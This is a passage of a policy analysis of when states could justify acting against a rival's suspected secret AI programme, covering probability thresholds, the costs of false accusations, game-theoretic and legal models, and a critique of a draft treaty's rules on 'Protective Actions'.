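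Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the truth about AI, as Mueller also stresses. A president who wrongly thinks a rival is weeks from unstoppable power may attack even if AI progress is really gradual. But belief in a large danger does not by itself make leaders accept poor evidence. Bush refused to bomb al-Kibar even though his agencies were highly confident it was a reactor.

Israel bombed it anyway, which is a better reason to worry about the premise than Cheney's remark. When several states share a suspicion, the least cautious can decide the outcome for all of them. If four states each had an independent 10 percent chance of attacking over a false report, the chance of at least one attack would be about 34 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country with an AI industry too weak to compete, which might prefer preventive war to falling permanently behind.

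States could also sabotage each other without suspecting any cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. Cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth in the model, but both choose sabotage. In the basic game this incentive comes from the payoffs, so proof that a rival was innocent would not remove it. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the game less stable, while shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation possible.

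The premise that leaders will act on small probabilities is therefore plausible for spying and covert interference, which states already carry out against each other. It is much less plausible for open attacks between nuclear powers, though one leader might take a risk that most others would refuse.

### Three probabilities in one

Cheney's remark combined the questions of whether scientists were helping al-Qaeda and what would happen if they were. This problem is worse with AI, because a leader's briefing on a "5 percent risk from a secret AI programme" could mean the chance that the programme exists, the chance that it would succeed, or the chance that its success would be catastrophic for other countries.

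Suppose that analysts see a 5 percent chance that the programme exists. If it does, they think it has a 20 percent chance of reaching its goal before anyone stops it. If it reaches its goal, they see a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of all three is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005

or 0.5 percent. A leader who applied a one percent rule to the first figure would act, and a leader who applied it to the product would not. Multiplying is correct only because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

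Confusing the figures makes an attack far too easy to justify. If an attack always worked and did harm only when the state was innocent, it would prevent the catastrophe in 0.5 percent of cases and hit an innocent state in 95 percent. It would therefore be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than 190 times as harmful as attacking an innocent state. A leader who mistook the 5 percent chance that the state is guilty for the chance of catastrophe would think that 19 times was enough.

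A superintelligence that could dominate the world might easily be 190 times as harmful as a small cyberattack on an innocent laboratory. But if a mistaken missile strike on a nuclear power had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 500 million people, F would be 50 million expected deaths. The harm from the superintelligence would then have to be worse than 9.5 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. On these figures, only someone who also counted future generations or had much stronger evidence could justify the strike.

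The overall probability of catastrophe is also not enough to decide whether to attack. Suppose the programme certainly exists but has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and success again has a 50 percent chance of being catastrophic. The overall chance of catastrophe is still 0.5 percent, but the leader does not risk accusing an innocent state. The leader has to weigh that chance against the harm of the attack itself, including any retaliation.

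Intelligence agencies can help much more with some of these estimates than with others. A defector or a missing shipment of chips can change the estimate of whether a programme exists. Spies may also learn something about the programme's chips, its methods and how long it can stay hidden, all of which affect its chance of success. But whether success would be catastrophic depends on what the other government would do with its power and whether anyone could control the AI. Inspecting a data centre cannot settle those questions, so officials may keep disagreeing about them however good their intelligence becomes.

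Some people who want to halt AI development argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI is unacceptable. Their argument resembles Cheney's rule, but the 10 percent is an estimate of how dangerous the technology is if someone builds it, not evidence that any particular state is building it in secret. Someone who accepts the argument can demand the same limits on every developer, beginning with those in their own country, without accusing anyone.

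In the calculation for a suspected programme, the 10 percent should be the last factor, the chance that success would be catastrophic. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the example becomes 5 percent times 20 percent times 10 percent, or 0.1 percent. A leader whose own country was building the same kind of AI also could not claim that stopping the rival would remove the danger.

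## What a false accusation costs

Every threshold probability calculated so far depends on F, the harm that a false accusation does. That harm can range from a charity's frozen bank account to hundreds of thousands of deaths, as in Iraq. A false accusation of hiding an AI programme could start a war between nuclear powers. It could also do slower damage by ending an agreement, restarting an AI race or leading other countries to ignore the accuser. People who favour early action have a reply to each of these concerns, and some of the replies are good.

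### War with a nuclear-armed state

Suppose the United States bombed several Chinese data centres because it wrongly suspected China of running a secret programme. China's leaders would know that no such programme existed, so the official reason for the attack would look like a pretext. They might conclude that the bombing was the start of a campaign against their military command or their nuclear weapons. Unlike a government that did have a secret programme, they could not hope to end the attacks by giving it up.

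An innocent government would also find it harder than a guilty one to stay quiet after an attack. Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed its undeclared reactor in 2007, and complaining loudly would have drawn attention to the reactor. A government with nothing to hide would want to show journalists the ruins, and the publicity would put more pressure on its leaders to retaliate.

A leader who bombs China on a one percent suspicion would be rash to count on the danger of nuclear war to restrain China's response. Defenders of early action can cite *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), which argues that conventional war between nuclear-armed states becomes much less likely when they have an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Perhaps, then, an innocent China would only protest. But such dangers presumably prevent wars by making leaders unwilling to start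 them, and that restraint would already have failed on the side that ordered the bombing.

### A broken agreement and a restarted race

A false accusation could also end an agreement without violence. The accuser believes its rival has cheated and resumes its own AI development. The rival notices and resumes too, rather than fall behind. The rival's chips are now doing the training the accuser suspected, and the accuser may take this as proof that it was right.

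The payoffs in Gan's game give a rough idea of the price. Let p be the chance that the rival is cheating. Restarting leads to a race, which is worth 1.0 either way. Staying in the pause yields 2.5 if the rival is honest and 0.6 if it is cheating. Restarting is therefore better only if

1.0 > 2.5(1 − p) + 0.6p

which means that p has to exceed 1.5/1.9, or about 79 percent. Gan does not calculate this threshold, because every finding in the game is true. It is high because racing is only 0.4 better than waiting while a rival advances, but 1.5 worse than a mutual pause. Someone who thinks that falling behind would be much worse than Gan assumes would get a lower figure. To bring it down to one percent, though, falling behind would have to be about 150 units worse than racing.

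In Gan's simulations of AI development, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race from the start, 27 percent if they first pause for a year while continuing safety research, and 2.3 percent if they pause for three years. On those figures, a false accusation that ended a three-year pause after one year would raise the risk by about 25 percentage points. The race would also be faster, because after a year of building data centres, a full-speed programme could do in about 11 months what would have taken 18 at the start.

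These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI removes the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the risk is still 79 percent after a two-year pause, so ending a pause early would probably do much less harm.

An accuser could promise to stop again if inspectors cleared its rival. But both countries would have to stop together, because in the game neither has a reason to leave a race first. They would need to negotiate a new agreement just after one had wrongly accused the other.

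Some critics of arms control would not miss the old agreement. The foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) argues that when American idealism about such deals meets reality, the results are "predictably disadvantageous" for the United States. That may justify refusing to sign a deal, but it is a poor reason to break one on a one percent suspicion, when the leader still thinks it 99 percent likely that the rival has no hidden programme.

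Agreements can survive accusations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, arms control is possible even when relations are tense, and people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Whether an agreement survives depends largely on how the accuser raises the matter. The British and American governments confronted Gorbachev privately about biological weapons, so if they had been wrong, he could have shown them without a public quarrel.

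### Lost credibility

Other governments judge an accusation partly by the accuser's record. Suppose an ally thinks an accuser is equally likely to be careful, with 80 percent of its accusations true, or careless, with only 20 percent true. The ally therefore gives the first accusation a 50 percent chance of being right. If it turns out to be false, the ally should raise the chance that the accuser is careless to 80 percent and lower the chance that its next accusation is right to 32 percent. After a second false accusation, that chance falls to 24 percent.

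The false accusation against Iraq reduced trust in some later accusations. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The British government blamed Syria's army and asked Parliament to support military action in principle. Parliament refused by 285 votes to 272, and the prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged during the debate that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. In early 2022 several European governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly for the same reason. The warnings were right, which shows that an accuser can recover some trust.

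Failing to act can damage a country's reputation too. *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe's 2012 dissertation (with a chapter coauthored by Muhammet Bas), considers a country that has agreements with several possible cheats. If it lets one of them cheat without punishment, the others may conclude that it will not enforce their agreements either, so acting early against a real violation can prevent later ones. Punishing an honest country does not have the same effect, because the others learn only that the accuser is willing to punish, not that it can identify who is cheating.

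### Planted evidence

A low standard of evidence makes it easier for a third party to start a quarrel between two countries. Suppose analysts see a 0.1 percent chance that a country has a secret programme. A forged document can raise this to one percent if analysts think such a document is ten times as likely to appear when a programme exists as when it doesn't. To reach 50 percent, the forged evidence would have to seem about a thousand times as likely. One fake shipping record might be enough to reach one percent, but reaching 50 percent would probably take several apparently unrelated sources.

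Many people might want to fabricate evidence against a country. A third country could gain from a conflict between its rivals, and exiles often want someone to overthrow the government they fled. Curveball, the defector who made up the story of Iraq's mobile germ laboratories, deceived the American government without another state's help. The accused country might also plant the evidence itself to make its accuser look foolish, a possibility an American official raised before the search of the *Yinhe*. Leaders can also exploit a suspicion they do not believe. If a treaty let its members leave after any suspicion of one percent or more, a country tired of it could almost always find such a suspicion.

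Defenders of early action can rightly point out that cheats also exploit a demand for near-proof, by keeping the visible evidence just below the level that would bring a response. But intelligence officers can expose some forgeries if leaders give them time, and leaders who treat a one percent chance as a certainty have little reason to wait.

### Fifty suspicions at one percent

A rule for acting on suspicions applies to every suspicion that comes along, so its errors add up. Suppose that a government learns of 50 possible secret programmes over several years, each with a one percent chance of being real, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one is real is

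1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.40

or about 40 percent. That is far too high for a responsible leader to ignore. But on average only half a programme in the 50 is real, so a government that attacks every suspect will hit 49.5 innocent targets.

If each attack on an innocent target had a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, attacking 49 or 50 of them would carry about a 63 percent chance of starting at least one. The government would then be more likely to cause a nuclear war by mistake than to have faced any real programme. Suspicions are seldom fully independent, because several may come from the same source or the same faulty assumption. This overlap makes it less likely that at least one suspicion is correct, but it does not change the average number of innocent targets.

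The government can investigate the 50 suspects instead of attacking them all or ignoring them all. Suppose its investigators can clear 95 percent of the innocent suspects while still flagging 90 percent of the real programmes. On average, about three suspects will remain, each with about a 15 percent chance of having a real programme. Questioning 50 governments would annoy many of them, but far less than attacking them would.

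### Deterrence and the safety of those who comply

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with an assurance. A warning to stop or be shot works only on someone who believes stopping will keep them safe. If a country expects punishment whether or not it runs a secret programme, the threat gives it no reason to go without one. The one percent doctrine weakens this assurance, because few countries with many chips and skilled researchers could convince a rival that the chance of a secret programme is below one percent.

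An extension of Gan's game, which does not appear in the original paper, shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that a false finding ends an agreement that both countries are keeping, and D the chance that a country that cheats gets caught in time. In both cases the countries return to the race. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than the race and a successful breakout 2.2 more, so complying pays when

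(1 − q) × 1.5 ≥ (1 − D) × 2.2

With no false findings, cheating stops being worthwhile when D reaches 32 percent, as in the original game. That threshold rises to 45 percent if q is 20 percent and to 66 percent if q is 50 percent, because a country gives up less by cheating when honest countries lose the agreement's benefits more often.

For the threat to deter cheating, a cheat's chance of escaping must be no more than about 68 percent of an honest country's chance of keeping the agreement. If the accuser is equally likely to accuse honest countries and cheats, D equals q and the threat deters no one, however often the accuser carries it out.

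False findings also reduce what countries will pay for monitoring. When q is 10 percent, the agreement is worth only 1.35 more than a race, and monitoring has to be better to deter cheating. Under Gan's main cost assumptions, and if q stays fixed, voluntary cooperation then ends after about 8 months of pause instead of 18.9. If q is above about 16 percent, the agreement cannot start.

Governments can raise D by accepting weaker evidence, but this also raises q. The values of D and q below are illustrative. The last two columns assume a country's rival complies and show how much better each choice is for that country than a race.

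| Standard of evidence | Cheat caught (D) | Kept agreement ended (q) | Complying | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 30% | 1% | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Strict | 40% | 5% | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Loose | 95% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Very loose | 97% | 97% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A country gains by cheating under both the strictest and the loosest standards. Under the loose standard, with a detection rate (D) of 95 percent and q at 90 percent, complying is still slightly better than cheating. But the agreement keeps only a tenth of its value, because nine times out of ten the countries end up racing although neither has cheated. An official who looked only at the detection rate would wrongly think the system worked very well.

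The strict standard deters cheating in this example and keeps almost all of the agreement's value. But some governments may cheat anyway, and they would escape detection 60 percent of the time. The moderate standard would catch them more often but would also end more honest agreements. With Gan's payoffs, moving from the strict standard to the moderate one benefits the watching country only if it thinks the rival is at least 65 percent likely to cheat regardless of the threat. A government that thought so would have had little reason to sign the agreement.

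### Models of attacks without proof

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models two states, one that can invest in weapons and a rival that can attack to stop it. When the rival can see the investment clearly, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and there is peace. When the investment might go undetected, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. Because the rival knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence.

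Such an attack can happen without panic or bad judgement. The rival has no reason to attack if the state never arms, but without the threat of attack, the state could safely arm. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) describes an early version of the model in which both sides can therefore act unpredictably, with the state arming only some of the time and the rival attacking only some of the time. Some of those attacks will hit a state that has not armed.

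In an article for the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the invasion of Iraq, a preventive war that they say followed ambiguous inspections and rested on "mistaken grounds". Their theory helps explain the decision to invade but doesn't justify it. In the model, the rival is uncertain because it cannot observe the investment, whereas in March 2003 inspectors were in Iraq and wanted more time.

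In Bas and Coe's 2012 model of the spread of new weapons, states can estimate when a rival might acquire one, but the date depends partly on chance. A state may therefore attack to prevent a shift in power that would never have happened, or wait and let a large one happen. Bas and Coe think the United States tolerated the Soviet bomb project after 1945 partly because it expected the work to take much longer than it did. They also find that states are more likely to attack now if they expect a war later. A false accusation could strengthen that expectation on both sides, even if nobody acts on the accusation at first.

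In their later model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016), one state works towards a bomb over time while another watches, waiting to attack until the bomb seems imminent. The early version in Coe's dissertation divides the work into two stages, and the watching state receives only occasional reports on which stage the programme has reached. If the reports stop, the watching state grows more suspicious and may eventually attack without any new evidence.

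Suppose that each year a programme has a 30 percent chance of finishing the early stage and, once it has, a 10 percent chance of finishing the late one. Under the formula in Coe's dissertation, if five years pass with no reports and no bomb, the estimated chance that the programme has reached the late stage rises from zero to 77 percent. The watching state has learned almost nothing, but a leader might hear "77 percent" and order an attack.

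This estimate assumes that the programme exists. In the model, a state without a non-proliferation deal always tries to build a bomb, because a bomb would win it larger concessions. A "mistaken" war is therefore one in which the attacker misjudged the programme's progress, not its existence. If analysts instead start with a 50 percent chance that the programme exists, five years with no sign of a bomb should lower that figure to about 42 percent, because a real programme might have produced one by then. The chance of a late-stage programme is then about 33 percent, less than half what analysts would estimate if they assumed that the programme existed.

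Better information about a programme's progress makes mistaken wars much rarer in the dissertation's simulations. It does not always reduce the total number of wars, since the watching state also detects more programmes that really are advanced. It also does not always prevent a state from building a bomb, because a rival that learns the programme is at an early stage may relax too much and give it time to succeed, as Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* explains. According to the dissertation, false reports would lead to more mistaken wars and make non-proliferation deals harder to enforce.

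Bas and Coe also tested their 2016 model on 219 cases from earlier research. Chicago Policy Review reports that a preventive attack occurred in about 6 percent of cases where estimates put the bomb less than four years away, and in 1.9 percent of the others. Governments seriously considered attacking more than 14 times as often when the bomb seemed close. This supports the idea that estimates of timing influence decisions to attack. But attacks were rare even when the bomb seemed close, so governments have seldom treated serious dangers as Cheney's rule would require.

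In other models, uncertainty is less likely to lead to war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that earlier theories predict too much war because they assume states can foresee changes in power. When states have to estimate those changes from past and present capabilities, they fight less often. *Hedging for Better Bets* studies a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one is hostile. Limited containment, short of war, reduces a hostile state's incentive to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, that evidence is enough to avert a preventive war even during a large shift in power. A leader unsure about another state's AI programme might learn more from export limits and a request for cooperation than from an attack, which would make even a friendly state hostile.

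### Why an innocent state may refuse inspectors

A country that refuses inspections may be innocent, though officials tend to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt because the country could often end the uncertainty by opening its sites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation. In its model, one state can arm and decides whether to admit inspectors, while the other can offer a deal, attack or build up its own weapons. Inspectors have to see enough to make cheating unattractive. But if they see too much, the inspecting state may prefer to use what it has learned to win a war or an arms race.

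In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, even over a decisive weapon that was quick to build. Deals fail when any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would put the other in danger. The model assumes that inspectors can miss cheating but never report it falsely. If they could report it falsely, an innocent state would have another reason to refuse a deal, since opening itself to inspection might lead to an accusation.

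Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam himself, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding of weapons without also learning about his security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he obstructed inspections mainly to stay alive and in power, and they reject the common explanation that he wanted Iran to think he still had weapons. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had them. Permanent inspections of every possible site could in principle have satisfied the United States, but Saddam could not have safely accepted them.

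The United States faced the same problem in the 1980s, when its own sites would have been open to inspection. It proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. Before the two countries agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a narrower method. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others.

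Inspections of data centres may need something similar, because inspectors, like spies, might learn how to copy a site's models or where to aim a missile. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, not this security risk, so an AI agreement could have much greater drawbacks than it does in the game.

If 90 percent of guilty states and 30 percent of innocent ones would refuse an inspection, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 1 percent to only about 3 percent. Officials who assumed that innocent states never refuse would treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

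## Standards of evidence for inspection, sanctions and attack

The main alternative to a single threshold for acting on suspected hidden programmes is a graded standard of evidence, under which a government may inspect on little evidence but needs more to impose sanctions and most of all to attack. If a country's refusal to admit inspectors raises the probability that it has a hidden programme from 1 percent to 3, that is a good reason to investigate further but a very poor reason to bomb it. Criminal law works in much the same way. Police can ask questions on a hunch, but they need firmer grounds to search a house, and a court needs far more to send someone to prison.

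### A threshold for each response

The grading follows from the formula for the threshold probability, (K + F)/(eL + F), because K and F both grow as the response gets harsher. In this example, L is 1,000 units and the other figures are illustrative:

| Response | K | F | Share of loss prevented (e) | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
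| Inspection | 1 | 1 | 10% | 2% | n/a |
| Sanctions | 10 | 20 | 20% | 14% | 24% |
| Attack | 100 | 200 | 50% | 43% | 56% |

The last column uses the same formula but counts only what the harsher response adds to K, F and e. This makes it the better guide for a leader with several options. At a probability of 50 percent, for example, an attack is better than doing nothing, but sanctions are better than either.

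Sanctions can require stronger evidence than an attack if they are ineffective. If they prevented only 2 percent of the loss, their threshold would be 75 percent, compared with about 50 percent for an attack, so a leader would go straight from inspection to attack. A short breakout time makes sanctions ineffective because they take months to hurt.

Inspections change the estimated probability of a hidden programme. Suppose analysts put it at 5 percent, and an inspection flags 90 percent of real programmes and 5 percent of innocent sites. A positive finding raises the estimate to 49 percent, which is enough for sanctions but not for an attack. A second, independent finding of the same quality would raise it to 94 percent.

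### When the law allows a state to strike first

The UN Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state has to wait until the attack has begun.

A looser test comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. On December 29, 1837, British forces from Upper Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. According to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*, the American secretary of state called this an "outrage", while the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada said it was necessary for self-defence. In 1841 a later secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, and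 leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's envoy accepted the test the next year but maintained Britain had met it.

Webster's wording permits force only when the need for self-defence is real and overwhelming and there is no time to check. A one percent suspicion would fail the first condition however little time was left.

In 2003 the legal scholar Michael Schmitt proposed judging self-defense by the "last window of opportunity" rather than by how soon an attack would come. A state could strike long before an attack if this was its last chance to defend itself effectively. In *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense*, published by Articles of War, he writes that the United States adopted this approach more than a decade ago. His original version still set a high standard of evidence, because the attack had to be "almost certainly going to occur" and the other side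 had to have committed itself irrevocably. Völkerrechtsblog contrasts this approach with one that looks for advanced preparations that outsiders can observe, which are much easier to prove than a settled intention.

Kevin Jon Heller argues against the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states in favour of it: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". He says the movement "explicitly" rejects the test, which is a little strong, because the passages he quotes rule it out without naming it.

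Heller's better argument is that the test is too easy to stretch. In 2022 Schmitt wrote that the enemy had to have the capability to attack. Three years later, discussing Israel's strikes on Iran, he thought it reasonable to accept the "likelihood of near-term acquisition" instead. Heller asks whether near-term means a week or a year, and whether "likelihood" means more likely than not or something closer to proof. He also points out that, oddly, a state with weak bombs might claim the right to attack earlier than the United States could, because buried sites pass out of its reach sooner.

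*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) argues that the 2026 attacks were legal, but acknowledges that a "large segment" of international lawyers disagree. However, Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* finds that commentators broadly accept anticipatory force when there is clear evidence of an armed attack in the fairly near future.

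The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem suggested judging imminence by several factors together. His list, which *JUSTICE* quotes, includes the probability of an attack, its likely scale and whether there will be other opportunities to act effectively. These correspond closely to p, L and the chance that checking comes too late. Like the formula, the list sets no minimum probability, so a frightened government could let an enormous L outweigh a tiny p.

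A secret AI programme fits all these tests badly, because training a model is not an armed attack. It might give a government the means to attack, but the government may not have decided to use them. If the fear is that the AI will escape its makers' control, nobody has decided to attack, so Schmitt's original test would not cover that case.

### The moral case and a price for being wrong

The philosopher David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), judged rules about war by what would happen if states generally followed them. He argued that a general permission for preventive war would make wars more common, because leaders misjudge distant threats and because two rivals could each claim the right to attack the other, giving both a reason to attack first. He made an exception for the likely victim of a rogue state, meaning a state whose violent record and growing arsenal made a later attack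 very probable. Unlike Cheney's rule, which requires no evidence about a state's intentions, this exception requires strong evidence.

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) were more willing to allow preventive force, but only within institutions that held states accountable for their claims. A government that wanted to attack would first have to enter a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence beforehand, and an impartial body would check afterwards whether that evidence was right. The attacker would face penalties if the evidence was wrong. States that had blocked a justified attack would also be held accountable.

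Penalties could improve even a selfish leader's decisions. In the earlier example, the leader who counted only his own country's losses had a threshold of one percent. Having to compensate the innocent country in full would raise it to 10 percent, the same as if he had counted that country's losses himself, and having to pay half would raise it to about 6 percent.

It is unclear who would collect this money from the United States or China, and no payment can compensate the dead. A leader might also expect to leave office before the money was due. A 2005 reply, *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*, went further, disputing that preventive force can be justified at all in the way Buchanan and Keohane describe. The requirement to present evidence first still has some value without the penalties. American officials in 2003 would have had to tell other governments in advance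 what finding would show that they were wrong about Iraq.

### Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's proposed agreement to halt work on superintelligence includes the most detailed rules yet for attacking a secret AI programme. Article XII calls these attacks "Protective Actions", and they range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. One version of the agreement is on the website If Anyone Builds It, and Scher and colleagues published a later one with commentary.

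Article XII of the treaty begins by invoking self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". For countries that sign, the treaty might count as consent to such attacks. But Article XII also covers countries that never signed, and the legal argument for attacking them is weak because developing AI is not an armed attack. The precedents that Scher and colleagues list do little to strengthen that argument. They include the June 2025 strikes on Iran, whose legality lawyers still dispute, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, when Iraq had already destroyed its chemical stockpile.

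A state may act when there is "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. Neither version defines "credible". In ordinary use, the word describes how believable the evidence is, not how probable the conclusion is. Suppose an engineer with a good record reports a secret data centre, and such a report is ten times as likely if the site exists as if it doesn't. Most people would call that credible evidence, but if the chance that the site exists was 1 percent before the report, it is still only about 9 percent afterwards.

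Scher's later paper on verification describes many possible kinds of evidence, including tips from whistleblowers, records of chip rentals and interviews with researchers. He suggests paying for tips, as the American financial regulator does. It offers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would increase both true and invented reports. Scher also suggests using lie detectors. Scientists have not established their reliability, but he argues that even weak signals can prompt further investigation. That is the right use for them, but nothing in Article XII prevents a government from calling the same weak signals credible and ordering a strike.

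Protective Actions must also be "necessary and proportionate", and the attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". Proportionality is a weak limit when the alternative is human extinction, because almost any attack looks proportionate unless the judgement also considers how likely extinction is.

Under the article, attacks are a last resort, and trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first. The responses are graded by severity, but the article requires no stronger evidence for a missile strike than for a cyberattack. The order also does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because the treaty is based on the premise that superintelligence could arrive quickly, a worried government could describe nearly any suspicion as time-sensitive.

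The emergency exception waives the requirement for sanctions but still requires credible evidence, so its wording does not restore the one percent rule. In practice it could, because a leader with little time has a lower threshold for acting and can interpret "credible" accordingly. The drafters could prevent this by requiring separate evidence of the emergency. A government would then have to show both that the programme exists and that it would probably finish before inspectors could reach it. A small hidden site that needed years to gain a decisive lead would seldom meet the second condition.

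The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but not its evidence. If a "measured" attack meets the article's requirements, other parties must not treat it as aggression or respond with reprisals or sanctions. The requirements concern the evidence available at the time, so they can protect an attacker who was honestly mistaken.

Afterwards, the treaty's Executive Council reviews the attack. In the website version, the council also reports to a conference of all the treaty's members. The later version drops that report, leaving the review to a council that initially consists of the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* says the council acts by unanimous consensus, so if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake, the council would apparently need American agreement to find the attack unjustified.

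The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the two countries that matter most, China and the United States, could each block inspections of their own sites. A Protective Action needs no advance approval. Either country would therefore need the other's consent to inspect a suspected site but could bomb it without anyone's consent, which reverses the graded standard.

An innocent country would have few ways to protect itself:

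- Before an attack, it could answer its accuser's questions and invite inspectors in.
- During an attack, it could not end a programme that did not exist. It could surrender its chips, including legal ones, or hope that the coalition or the attacker declared the threat over.
- After an attack, it could complain about misuse of Protective Actions. The attacker would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Neither the dispute procedure nor Article XII provides for compensation.

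Leaving the treaty would not help either. The country would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters, and it would still be open to attack afterwards.

Scher and colleagues give reasonable grounds for writing such an article. They think frightened governments would attack anyway, so a treaty that mentions force can at least limit it, and that a clear threat deters cheating better than a vague one. They also set short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before acting. The article would serve these aims better if it required stronger evidence for an attack than for an inspection and had uninvolved states conduct the review.

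### Making time to check

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another state finds suspicious. Under MIRI's draft, the host has 24 hours to open the site once the council approves the inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Both sides choose the inspectors from lists agreed in advance. By comparison, the Americans needed about nine months to get into Kumchang-ri.

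The model for inspections is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or an inspection of their own sites in return.

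An automatic inspection quota could avoid the embarrassment of making an accusation. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared sites without accusing anyone. MIRI's draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and that cap could become a right to 20 inspections. A cheating country might then build decoys to use up the visits. If it had 50 suspicious sites, inspectors would need two and a half years to see them all, so they would still have to rank the sites by how suspicious they were.

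Stated confidence levels help with the ranking. Under an American directive on intelligence analysis, analysts should distinguish how likely a judgement is from how confident they are in it. On the directive's scale, "almost no chance" covers 1 to 5 percent, so Cheney's threshold is its lowest value. If analysts think a secret programme is unlikely but have low confidence because they have only one source, another source could change the estimate a lot, so checking is worthwhile. If they have high confidence after years of good access, checking again will probably change little. The labels can still mislead, as "high confidence" did about Iraq, unless leaders also ask what evidence the confidence is based on.

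A quick question to the other government might settle some alarms without an inspection. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' confirmations, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

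By November 17, neither the United States nor China had said publicly who would staff their AI incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. Such reports would help if an American model broke into a Chinese network by accident, but they would do much less about a secret programme, which no government would report. To address secret programmes, the two sides would also have to agree that either could use the channel to ask about a suspicion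 and expect an answer by a deadline.

### The objection that checking helps cheats

A guilty government can use each of these procedures to delay. It can dispute the choice of inspectors, answer a question with a request for clarification, or promise a reply that never comes. Officials reluctant to act can also stall by asking their own analysts for more confidence than the evidence can support. Talks between the United States and China have already stalled once without any accusation of cheating, at a 2024 meeting in Geneva. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes that meeting and recommends keeping the new talks modest and technical. That might keep them going but would leave suspicions about secret programmes to some other forum.

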